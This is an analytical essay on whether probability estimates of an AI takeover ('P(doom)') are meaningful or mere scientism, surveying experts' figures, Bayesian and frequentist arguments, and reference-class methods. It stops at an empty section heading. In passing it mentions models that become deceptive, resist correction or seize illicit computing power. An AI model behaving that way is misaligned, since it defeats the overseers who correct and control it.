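# The charge of scientism against probability estimates of an AI takeover

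## The estimates and the charge of scientism

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have argued that people will one day build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Some of them, and many AI researchers after them, fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control of the future from humanity, whether or not humanity dies out. A takeover is one form of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about such a catastrophe often estimate its probability and call the figure their P(doom).

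Critics argue that a figure such as 10% looks like a scientific result though no science produced it, and that the people who calculate such figures leave out the companies, governments and customs on which the outcome depends. Philosophers have long used the word "scientism" for misplaced trust in the methods of natural science, or for using the outward form of those methods where they contribute nothing.

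### From the Singularitarians to the laboratories

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He was hopeful about it, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

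Good also gave rough odds, judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge's "Singularity" is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people's existing models of the future stop working. Based on the trend in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered human extinction a possible result but gave it no probability. He reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others held a view of the neuron that implied the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the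 second group was right, the Singularity might never happen.

The word "Singularitarian" dates from 1991, when the futurist Mark Plus used it for anyone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, gave it a more active meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he reserved it for people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring it about. He insisted that the Singularity is a "natural, non-mystical" event, and asked anyone who identified it with a religious apocalypse to keep the two terms apart. He also graded activism in percentages, with 25% for helping when an occasion turns up, 50% for looking for occasions and 80% for full-scale planning. These percentages are not probabilities, and the tone is half playful, but they are a small example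 of what critics complain about, because "a little", "more" and "a lot" would convey just as much.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted the Singularity would occur around 2045. He defined a Singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. *Singularitarianism*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, notes that this definition loosened the term. In current use, the term means someone who expects superintelligence in the medium term and believes people should act now to shape the result.

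Fear of superintelligence appeared early in the movement. In 2000 Yudkowsky acknowledged that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, and within months of founding his institute he had turned from hastening the event to making it safe. By 2023 the worry had spread well beyond people who used the old label. That year the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research body, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 journal articles on the subject, list the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the notable signatories of these texts. They also report that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, echoed the extinction warning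 before the European Parliament in September 2023. The one-sentence statement gives no probability, and a person can share the worry without quoting a P(doom).

### What the numbers are estimates of

Many people quote a P(doom), which is a credence, or a degree of belief expressed as a probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the figures of a dozen well-known people beside the result of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Another set comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for their excellent records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give its results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

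| Whose estimate | Date | Event | Time limit | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | late 2022 | human extinction due to AI | by 2100 | 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | late 2022 | human extinction due to AI | by 2100 | 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI researchers (mean) | 2023 | human extinction | within 100 years | 14.4% | Grey and Segerie |
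| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | in a list of September 2025 | "doom" | none listed | 99.9% | Grey and Segerie |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | same list | "doom" | none listed | over 95% | Grey and Segerie |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | same list | "doom" | none listed | 46% | Grey and Segerie |
| Yoshua Bengio | same list | "doom" | none listed | 20% | Grey and Segerie |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | same list | "doom" | none listed | 10–25% | Grey and Segerie |
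| Geoffrey Hinton | same list | "doom" | none listed | 10–20% | Grey and Segerie |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | same list | "doom" | none listed | under 0.01% | Grey and Segerie |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | same list | "doom" | none listed | 0% | Grey and Segerie |

The personal figures are less reliable than they look in a neat column. They are second-hand, since Grey and Segerie cite Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI for them. The list is dated September 2025, but the speakers may have given their numbers earlier and may have changed their minds since. Grey and Segerie warn that many of the speakers name no time limit, and that "doom" means extinction to some and permanent disempowerment to others. They still think the numbers are useful for setting priorities.

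These differences are large enough to make people who agree seem to disagree. Someone who expects AI systems to take control but leave people alive could consistently give 3% for extinction and 20% for doom. Time limits matter just as much. The same belief, that the risk is a constant 0.1% a year, implies a risk of about 7% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 (1 − 0.999^74) and about 63% over a thousand years.

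The mean and median of the same survey answers can differ widely. If nine respondents answer 1% and one answers 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The 14.4% in the table is a mean and the 3% is a median, so the gap between them doesn't show that expert opinion shifted between 2022 and 2023.

Other published estimates are conditional. Bareis and colleagues report that the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at roughly 0.05%, given progress in language agents, which are systems built on large language models. This estimate concerns how much one kind of design would help, so it is not directly comparable to Bengio's 20%.

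Differences of definition might explain a factor of five or ten, but they are unlikely to explain the factor of about ten thousand between LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. Another concern is pseudo-precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence can support. The decimals in 0.38% are defensible, since a median over many answers can fall anywhere. A single person's 46% is harder to defend if it implies that 45% and 47% would have been mistakes.

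### What scientism means

The philosopher Susan Haack traced the history of the word "scientism" in *Six Signs of Scientism* (2012). In the mid-nineteenth century it was neutral and meant the habits and manner of speech of a man of science. It became negative in the early twentieth century, when some people promised that the methods of physics would transform the understanding of human behaviour. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of the complaint in a 1942 essay, "Scientism and the Study of Society", where he called scientism a "prejudice" and a "slavish imitation of the method and language of science". Ten years later he wrote of the "tyranny" that the techniques of the sciences had exercised over other subjects. Haack explains that he had in mind social scientists who tried to look as much like physicists as possible, although their subject matter was radically different.

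Hayek's warning applies to only part of a forecast of AI takeover, the part about what firms, armies and legislatures will do with the machines. The forecast also concerns what the machines will be able to do, and the methods of engineering are suited to that question.

Haack's own account is broader. She uses "scientism" to mean exaggerated deference to science and lists six signs of it: using "scientific" as a term of praise; adopting the manners, trappings and technical terms of science regardless of their usefulness; being preoccupied with the line between science and pseudoscience; being preoccupied with "the scientific method"; looking to the sciences for answers beyond their scope; and denying the worth of other kinds of inquiry, or of activities such as poetry and art.

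The borrowed trappings matter most here. Haack's showpiece is a "law" of criminal behaviour that David Abrahamson published in 1960:

C = (T + S) / R

In Abrahamson's formula, C = (T + S)/R, C is the criminal act, T the person's criminal tendencies, S the total situation and R the person's resistance. Nobody has a unit for T, S or R, so the addition and division can't be carried out. Read literally, the formula implies that doubling a man's tendencies, the badness of his situation and his resistance would leave him exactly as criminal as before. Abrahamson had no grounds for that claim and presumably did not mean it. He had only the idea that temptation and character push in opposite directions, which is true and can be stated without algebra.

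Haack does not object to other fields borrowing tools from the sciences. Historians have used a cyclotron to compare the ink of early printed bibles, and DNA tests to investigate whether Thomas Jefferson fathered the children of Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. In both cases, historians learned something they could not have learned without these tools. One can test the usefulness of a P(doom) in a similar way, by replacing the number with a word and seeing what the reader can no longer do.

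Replacing a number with words sometimes loses very little. If a speaker says "20%" to convey alarm, "a serious risk" would serve as well. But if LeCun and Yampolskiy had both said that the risk was "worth thinking about", readers would have missed the disagreement that their numbers reveal. Numbers also let people combine one belief with another, weigh a cost against a harm, or notice that they have contradicted themselves. So a P(doom) can be legitimately useful even when it is only a report of somebody's opinion. Whether it is a mere trapping of science depends on how its author and readers use it.

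The word "scientism" can also be abused. Haack observes that defenders of religious knowledge, or of the independence of ethics, sometimes dismiss their critics as "scientistic" without answering their arguments. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the accusation an all-purpose smear when religious critics attacked him. *The Problem with Scientism* (2018), on the Blog of the APA, sensibly replies that people also misuse "pseudoscience" and "skepticism", yet nobody proposes abandoning those words. A critic who uses the word should still explain which deference is misplaced and why.

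### The complaint in other words

Critics of AI risk estimates often make the complaint in other terms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "pseudo-quantification" makes speculation pass for something better. Bareis and colleagues find a "reductionist worldview" among people who study existential risk, by which they mean the assumption that one can formalize, calculate and model any event, however complex. Both phrases resemble Haack's description of borrowing the trappings of science. In 2008, the science journalist John Horgan made a different accusation when he called visions of the Singularity "pseudoscientific". Calling something pseudoscience means denying that it is science, and Haack counts a preoccupation with the boundary between science and non-science as itself a sign of scientism. She thinks it is better to ask whether the evidence is any good.

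Under all these labels critics run together four claims:

1. The number has no meaning.
2. The number has a meaning, but no method supports it.
3. The calculation leaves out society.
4. The number gives its author an authority that the author has not earned.

A person can accept one of these without accepting the others, and some of them are hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks the number is meaningless believes that a one-time event like an AI takeover has no probability. On that view, 10% is no more accurate than 90%, and no estimate can be too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk, so they must grant that the numbers mean something. Their objection is that the numbers are poorly supported.

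Someone who asks about support accepts that Bengio's 20% reports what he really believes, and asks what it is based on. It might be based on a reference class, the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates how often a new event will occur. It might also come from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, or from elicitation, which means asking people for their probabilities. In the case of elicitation, it matters how good those people are at forecasting. Forecasters show their skill by calibration, which means that over many forecasts, the things to which they gave 70% should happen about 70% of the time. A scoring rule, a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known, turns their record into a score. Such checks are hardest to apply to a tail risk, an event of very low probability and very large harm. If every kind of support fails, the situation is one of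 Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable risks from situations too poorly understood for anyone to calculate the odds. A lack of support does not favor optimists, since Andreessen's 0% needs a method as much as Yampolskiy's 99.9% does.

The complaint that the estimates leave out society is narrower. An analyst could have excellent evidence for every technical step in a forecast but ignore legislatures, or could include legislatures, markets and armies but guess at every value. Leaving out society could also make an estimate too high or too low, because a law might stop a dangerous project and a commercial race might speed it up. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 journal articles in their sample discussed the material, institutional or economic conditions of the futures they described. The result is striking for journal articles,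 but it is weaker evidence about the blogs, books and commentaries that the sample excluded and that, as they acknowledge, dominate the debate.

Unearned authority depends on how audiences behave, so even a sound number can have it. An astronomer who correctly calculates the odds of an asteroid impact has no special authority on which country should pay to deflect it, but a minister might well ask her about that too. A baseless number, meanwhile, may do no harm if nobody listens to it. An adviser could coherently think that a P(doom) is meaningful, that a careful survey gives it a little support, that the models behind it are naive about politics, and that ministers are far too impressed by it.

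## Whether a one-time event can have a probability

The most radical complaint against a P(doom) is that the number has no meaning, because an AI takeover would happen at most once. Whether the complaint is right depends on what a probability is. The sentence "there is a 10% chance of AI takeover" is meaningful under one standard interpretation of probability and meaningless under another.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

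On the frequency view, a probability is the share of a large class of similar cases in which something happens. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), opens with an example from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure, but it describes London's children as a group, not any one child. Richard von Mises, the mathematician who developed the strictest modern version of the view, therefore held that the probability of a single person's death has no meaning.

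Unlike the London child, an AI takeover does not belong to a class that anybody has counted. On the frequency view, the 10% would have to mean that takeovers follow in a tenth of the cases where a civilization builds superintelligence, and nobody has observed even one such case. A strict frequentist should therefore reject the 10% estimate, but must then also reject "the government will probably lose the next election", as well as both "an AI takeover is very unlikely" and "an AI takeover is very likely". Cosmos Institute does not go that far, and accepts that subjective probabilities help people think about new events when they lack good data.

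The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, working independently in Italy, treated a probability as a credence, or degree of belief, that a person's bets reveal. A woman has a credence of 0.1 in AI takeover if she thinks 10 cents is a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if a takeover happens and nothing otherwise. Her 10% describes her own uncertainty. De Finetti later wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it does not exist outside the minds of uncertain people. On this view, assigning a probability to a takeover is no harder than assigning one to a coin toss, since a person can be unsure of either.

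### What the betting argument rules out

Ramsey and de Finetti thought that there are limits on which credences a person may hold. Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.3 in takeover and 0.8 in no takeover. She will pay $0.30 for a ticket that returns $1 if a takeover happens, and $0.80 for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.6, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $0.90 and be certain to collect $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to exactly 1. Similar arguments about bets support the other basic rules of probability, and philosophers call credences that obey these rules coherent.

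Nobody could collect on a takeover, but the argument doesn't depend on anyone being paid. The two tickets together amount to a guaranteed dollar, and Anna values them at $1.10 in total, so she contradicts herself whether or not she ever bets.

Coherence is a weak requirement, however. Suppose Ben gives takeover 5% and no takeover 95%, while Carla gives the reverse. Each would pay $1 for the pair of tickets and get exactly $1 back. If Carla bought the takeover ticket from Ben for 50 cents, each would expect to gain 45 cents. One of them would lose that bet, but the argument doesn't show which of them is being unreasonable.

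Even Marc Andreessen's estimate of 0% is coherent, since a person can consistently pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 if an AI takeover happens and $1 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Cosmos Institute goes too far when it calls the figure a logical impossibility on the grounds that nobody can rule out an event whose conditions no one has tested. The estimate does violate a separate and sensible rule, that one should keep some credence for anything that could happen.

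### Whether anything could show the number wrong

*Not Even Wrong* takes its title from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who used the phrase for a theory so far from any evidence that nobody could prove it false. Cosmos Institute makes the same charge against P(doom). Either outcome is consistent with an estimate of 30%, so nothing that happens can show it was wrong. If Graunt had doubled his figure for child deaths, by contrast, he could have been corrected from the parish registers. The essay compares AI researchers to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Even an estimate that matched the real risk would match it by luck, because nothing in the method connects it to the world.

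No single event can refute a probability between 0 and 1, so the argument about the 30% applies to every such probability. A coin that lands heads does not refute 50%, and a dry day does not refute a 30% chance of rain. But people can test a whole set of forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander relied on this in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. His example is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, who might tell a client that a president has a 17% chance of impeachment. Although the impeachment can happen only once, if at all, the team's forecasts as a set are well calibrated, and an oil trader who used them would do better over the years than one who picked figures at random. Alexander thinks it perverse to deny that such a number is the chance of impeachment. He says anyone who insists can call it a "shmrobability" and then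 treat it exactly like a probability. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20%.

Statistical theory supports part of this. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that making predictions about many individuals at once makes it easier to choose the right comparison class, though it can't remove the difficulty for one individual. A good record across a set of predictions therefore doesn't establish that the 17% for this president is correct, and it gives even less assurance about the 20% for AI.

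Cosmos Institute accepts that a good record matters but replies that superforecasters earned theirs on short-range questions, where they had similar past events to draw on and were corrected promptly when they erred. That is a fair reply, but it changes the objection from a claim that the 20% can't be wrong to a claim that there is little reason to trust the person who gives it. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of reliability. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and they call their own argument empirical. They allow that forecasts of AI catastrophe could become reliable, though they don't expect it.

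The essay also claims that a probability can describe the world only if it is based on a collection of similar events. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay offered a counterexample, a symmetrical die with 1,500 sides. Nobody has thrown one, yet the chance of any given side is 1 in 1,500. Another reply pointed out that such a die would be almost a ball, so small manufacturing flaws might affect how it landed. Both comments are right. A model can stand in for past cases, and the probability is then as good as the model. The die's shape is well understood apart from small flaws, but nobody has a comparable model of what a superintelligence would do or how governments would respond to it.

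### Uncertainty that looks like risk

Cosmos Institute's other main argument comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether a situation is ordinary enough to group with others. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. His examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and he thought there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability for either.

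Followers of Ramsey and de Finetti reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because anyone can name a price for a bet on a European war, and so can have a credence in it. Cosmos Institute objects that the uncertainty is still there and only looks like risk. Its essay compares this to firms assigning exact probabilities to unprecedented market conditions because their spreadsheets require a number.

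Alexander would say that this misunderstands what a probability is for. He asks for the chance of heads from a fair coin, from a coin with an unknown bias, and from some unidentified process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time, although we know very different amounts about the three cases. He argues that a probability gives the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. This is a good defence of the person giving the estimate, but it leaves most of Knight's concern standing, because a 10% from an insurer's tables looks the same in print as a 10% that is a guess, and newspaper readers can seldom ask which it is.

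Alexander's argument is weaker when he says that a person with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should be at 50%. Complete ignorance doesn't determine a probability, because the answer depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Equal shares for "takeover" and "no takeover" give takeover 50%, but equal shares for "takeover with extinction", "takeover with survivors" and "no takeover" give it 67%. Alexander's argument depends little on the 50%, because he immediately adds that people do know relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. The blogger titotal describes a related mistake in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant Yellowstone eruption within 50 years at 5%, while the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed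 has assumed that whatever he doesn't understand must be fairly likely, even though his estimate sounds humble.

Probabilities in general depend on how one describes the event, and Hájek (2007) gives the best-known account of this problem in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Frequentists have long had to explain which class a case belongs to. A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons has a different chance of reaching 80 depending on whether he is classed as a man of 50, a smoker or a runner. Hájek argues that rival theories of probability face versions of the same problem. Some versions of those theories avoid it, but only by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Bare coherence is an example, since Ben and Carla are both coherent and a third person would have no basis for choosing whom to follow. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class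 Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the point about medicine, where a doctor who calls a patient's probability a credence still has to decide which objective facts should shape it.

Cosmos Institute uses Hájek's argument against P(doom), saying that extinction by AI might count as a new technology going wrong, as the loss of a species or as a transition in the nature of intelligence, and that each description suggests a different number. That is true, but the argument applies to the marathon runner as well, and nobody concludes that doctors should stop giving prognoses. Hájek himself proposes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. The runner has one chance given his age and another given his age and his smoking, but he has no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which condition a person ought to use. Applied to AI, his proposal means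 that a bare "10%" is incomplete. The speaker has to add "given what I know about X", and a listener can then ask whether X is the right condition to use.

Probability estimates may leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much this can change a result. He takes a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four ways for humanity to survive powerful AI. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the others have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. Adding a catch-all for unknown ways to survive, also with a 50% chance of failing, lowers this to about 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate ways, each with the same chance of failing, the chance of doom falls to about 0.4%. Nobody can say how many unknown ways there are, and Grossi concludes that the probability of doom probably has neither a definite value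 nor a definite range. His case against a definite value is strong, but he goes too far in rejecting a definite range, at least for this example. Another way to survive can only lower the chance of doom, so 6.25% is an upper limit if the four 50% figures are right. There is more reason to doubt those figures than the limit that follows from them.

### How evidence moves a credence

If Ben and Carla are both coherent, evidence may bring their credences closer together, and we can calculate how far. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a credence of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. When new evidence arrives, a coherent person multiplies their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

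Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of a takeover at 2% and a worrier puts it at 50%. Both then see an experimental result that they consider five times as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not. The sceptic's odds rise from 1/49 to 5/49, or a probability of about 9%, and the worrier's rise from 1 to 5, or about 83%. The table shows the effect of further independent results of the same strength.

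| Results seen | Sceptic | Worrier | Gap in percentage points | Worrier's odds divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 48 | 49 |
| 1 | 9% | 83% | 74 | 49 |
| 2 | 34% | 96% | 62 | 49 |
| 3 | 72% | 99% | 27 | 49 |
| 4 | 93% | 99.8% | 7 | 49 |

Evidence changes both credences, so neither is merely a mood. But the ratio of their odds never changes, and after one result they are further apart in percentage points than at the start. They end up close together only because several strong results all supported the same conclusion. Andreessen's estimate of 0% would not change, because five times zero is zero.

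Much therefore depends on whether strong evidence is available before the event. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that for AI it mostly isn't. Another year without disaster is about as likely if disaster is coming later as if it never comes. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the year barely changes either person's estimate. They may also disagree about whether a result makes takeover more or less likely. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person might see a step towards takeover and the other a way to repair the software. With asteroids, by contrast, routine observations of orbits move all competent astronomers towards the same figure.

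A commenter on the essay asked about aliens who see a moon-sized object heading for their planet, which has never suffered an impact. The commenter thought the aliens could surely work out their chances from physics, and that people could likewise learn a lot about AI from what they already know of algorithms, economics and politics. The essay's author replied that the aliens agree on the mechanism, while people who argue about AI do not. That disagreement explains why convergence is slow, but it doesn't establish that the ratio is near 1. That is an empirical claim about each piece of evidence, and a year without disaster is unusually uninformative.

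In its essay, Cosmos Institute praises safety researchers for predicting that certain kinds of training will produce deceptive behaviour, or that models above some level of ability will resist correction, because experiments can refute such predictions. But if those experiments bear on takeover, a person's credence in takeover should change with the results, and anyone who refuses to change it is making a mistake that others can point out. Cosmos Institute is right that no tested model determines how much the credence should change. People must judge that for themselves, which is a serious weakness, but their estimates can still respond to evidence.

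The LessWrong essay suggests a practical way to reduce this weakness. People who disagree could settle in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether everyone should raise or lower their estimates if it occurred. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own. The two sides could then no longer both treat the event's occurrence, or its continued absence, as confirming their own views.

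### Ranges in place of points

Some philosophers and statisticians accept credences but don't require them to be single numbers. They allow a person with thin evidence to have an imprecise credence, such as "somewhere between 2% and 50%". Alexander gives 50% for both a fair coin and the unidentified process, whereas this approach gives exactly 50% for the coin and a wide range around it for the process. The range also shows the ignorance that critics say an exact figure hides. Narayanan and Kapoor are sympathetic to the underlying idea, noting in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that a forecaster's real belief tends to be a wide range.

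In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends a related method to policymakers. He gives the example of a six-sided die known to have stars on one side and no stars on two others, with the remaining three sides unknown. The probability of rolling stars is then somewhere between 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in stars, and 4/6, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance, and learning what is on the other three sides would close it, leaving an ordinary probability.

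A range of probabilities is harder to act on than a single number. If a safety measure is worth its cost only when the chance of takeover is above 10%, a government should reject it at 2% and adopt it at 50%, but a range from 2% to 50% doesn't settle the choice. The government could act on the highest figure and ignore the lowest, or pick a point in the middle, but either way it would be back to using a single number.

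In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets to point out a stranger problem with giving a range of probabilities. Adapted to takeover, the first bet loses $10 if a takeover happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if a takeover happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Suppose a woman's credence in a takeover runs from 10% to 80%. The first bet looks good to her at 10% and bad at 80%, and the second looks bad at 10% and good at 80%. If she may refuse any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, she may refuse each bet when it is offered and miss the certain $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that she should plan for the two bets together, but then they need a rule that requires her to do so.

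A range also doesn't necessarily shrink as someone learns more. For example, the experimental result in the table widens a range of 2% to 50% into one of 9% to 83%. The ends of a range need reasons too, and someone who can't defend 10% against 12% may find it just as hard to defend a lower limit of 2% against 3%. Ranges are still the more honest way to report weak evidence, though they don't strengthen it.

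### The sense in which the number is meaningless

The claim that one-time events have no probabilities fails unless its defender also gives up probabilities for election results and individual patients' outcomes. A person who reports a 10% credence in AI takeover is saying something meaningful. She is committed, for example, to a 90% credence that there will be no takeover, and to raising the 10% if new evidence points toward one.

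The complaint is much stronger against the wording "*the* probability of AI takeover is 10%". That wording suggests a quantity like the half-life of radium, on which careful people would converge. At present, Ben and Carla have no shared body of evidence that forces them towards one value, so there is no single probability for "the" to refer to. A reader who takes the 10% as a fact about the world is taking the speaker to know more than they could.

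The event can also be too vague to have a probability. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* makes this point about the "permanent loss of humanity's potential". A loss is permanent only if no recovery ever follows, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that. Forecasters have to substitute something checkable, such as extinction by 2100, and any probability they give is for that event instead.

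## Estimating from past cases and trends

Insurers estimate a customer's chance of a car accident by choosing a reference class, such as all drivers in the customer's city, and finding the share of those drivers who had an accident last year. If they know the customer's age and type of car, they can narrow the class. No class is uniquely correct, as the case of the marathon runner showed, but for car insurance the choice matters little. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that the estimates might differ by about 20% depending on which records the insurer uses.

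Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates from past cases get less reliable as the new event gets less like the old ones. Political events are harder to forecast than car accidents. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for studying superforecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He believes such classes are still useful. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much less like past events than a Greek exit was. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for it. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps with the main questions, which are whether people will build a superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it. They call the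 difference one of degree, so a reference class that was similar enough would meet their objection.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff collected six kinds of past case that the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence might resemble. He derived a frequency for extinction over 50 years from five of them.

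| Past cases | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable species arrives | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as supernovas and biological weapons | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The estimate in the first row depends heavily on which species are counted as newly intelligent. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them, so if humans are the only relevant case, the frequency is 50%. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven species of great ape have never driven anything extinct, so counting all eight gives 6.25%. Counting all 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%.

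Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The choice of average changes the result more than a hundredfold, from about 4% with an ordinary weighted mean to about 0.03% with a geometric mean, which gives small values more influence.

He also estimated what share of humanity's resources AI would control, using cases such as the land that humans have taken from other animals and the share of the economy that governments spend. The result was between 5% and 60%. He calls this control "takeover", but it need not be permanent or harmful, and he notes that it could improve humanity's prospects.

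Freitas-Groff accurately describes the work as rough and non-academic. For example, his extrapolation of the share of the economy that AI could automate has a lowest value of 34.3% and a weighted mean of 30.5%, although an average cannot be below the lowest value. He also had to decide which past inventions had ever seemed threatening, and because none has yet caused human extinction, the estimates based on them depend heavily on his starting assumptions. He offers the results as starting points that people should adjust.

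He responds to the charge that each side will just pick the class it likes by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a forecaster who names a class shows what an estimate depends on. In his collection, people who think mainly about what humans did to other animals should worry most. Readers learn more from this than from a bare "10%". Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains, though, because most of the classes describe what might happen after superhuman AI arrives and leave open whether it will.

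### Choosing which years to count

Counting is hardest when an event has never happened, since the observed frequency is then zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way round this. His rule begins by treating every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and then lets each uneventful year count against the higher ones. After n uneventful years, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is

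m / (n + m + 1)

The formula comes from averaging over all values of the yearly chance, p. For a given p, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)^n, which averages to 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the chance of n + m quiet years averages to 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that n quiet years will be followed by m more, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

There are 74 years from 2026 to 2100, so m is 74. AI research began as a field in 1956, which gives 70 years without a takeover and a probability of 74/145, or 51%. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and counting all of those years as takeover-free gives 74/300,075, or 0.025%. The two answers differ by a factor of about 2,000, although the only difference between the calculations is how many past years they count.

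The rule can be applied to both classes, but that does not make them equally good. Nobody had a computer in the Stone Age, so a year without an AI takeover then is no evidence about AI, and an analyst has good reason to reject the 300,000 years. But the same reason counts against most of the years since 1956, when no machine was remotely capable of taking over. An analyst who counted only the years in which a superintelligence existed would have n = 0, and the rule would give 74/75, or about 99%. That figure comes entirely from the starting assumption that every possible value of the yearly chance is equally likely.

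The 51% also depends heavily on that assumption. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a different one that gives extra weight to chances near 0 and near 1, which would lower the 51% to about 30%. Laplace's rule would also give a 51% chance that an AI system becomes pope by 2100, since that hasn't happened in 70 years either. Few people would accept this, because the count leaves out what they know about cardinals. It also leaves out what they know about AI, and most of the argument should be about that.

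### Extending a trend

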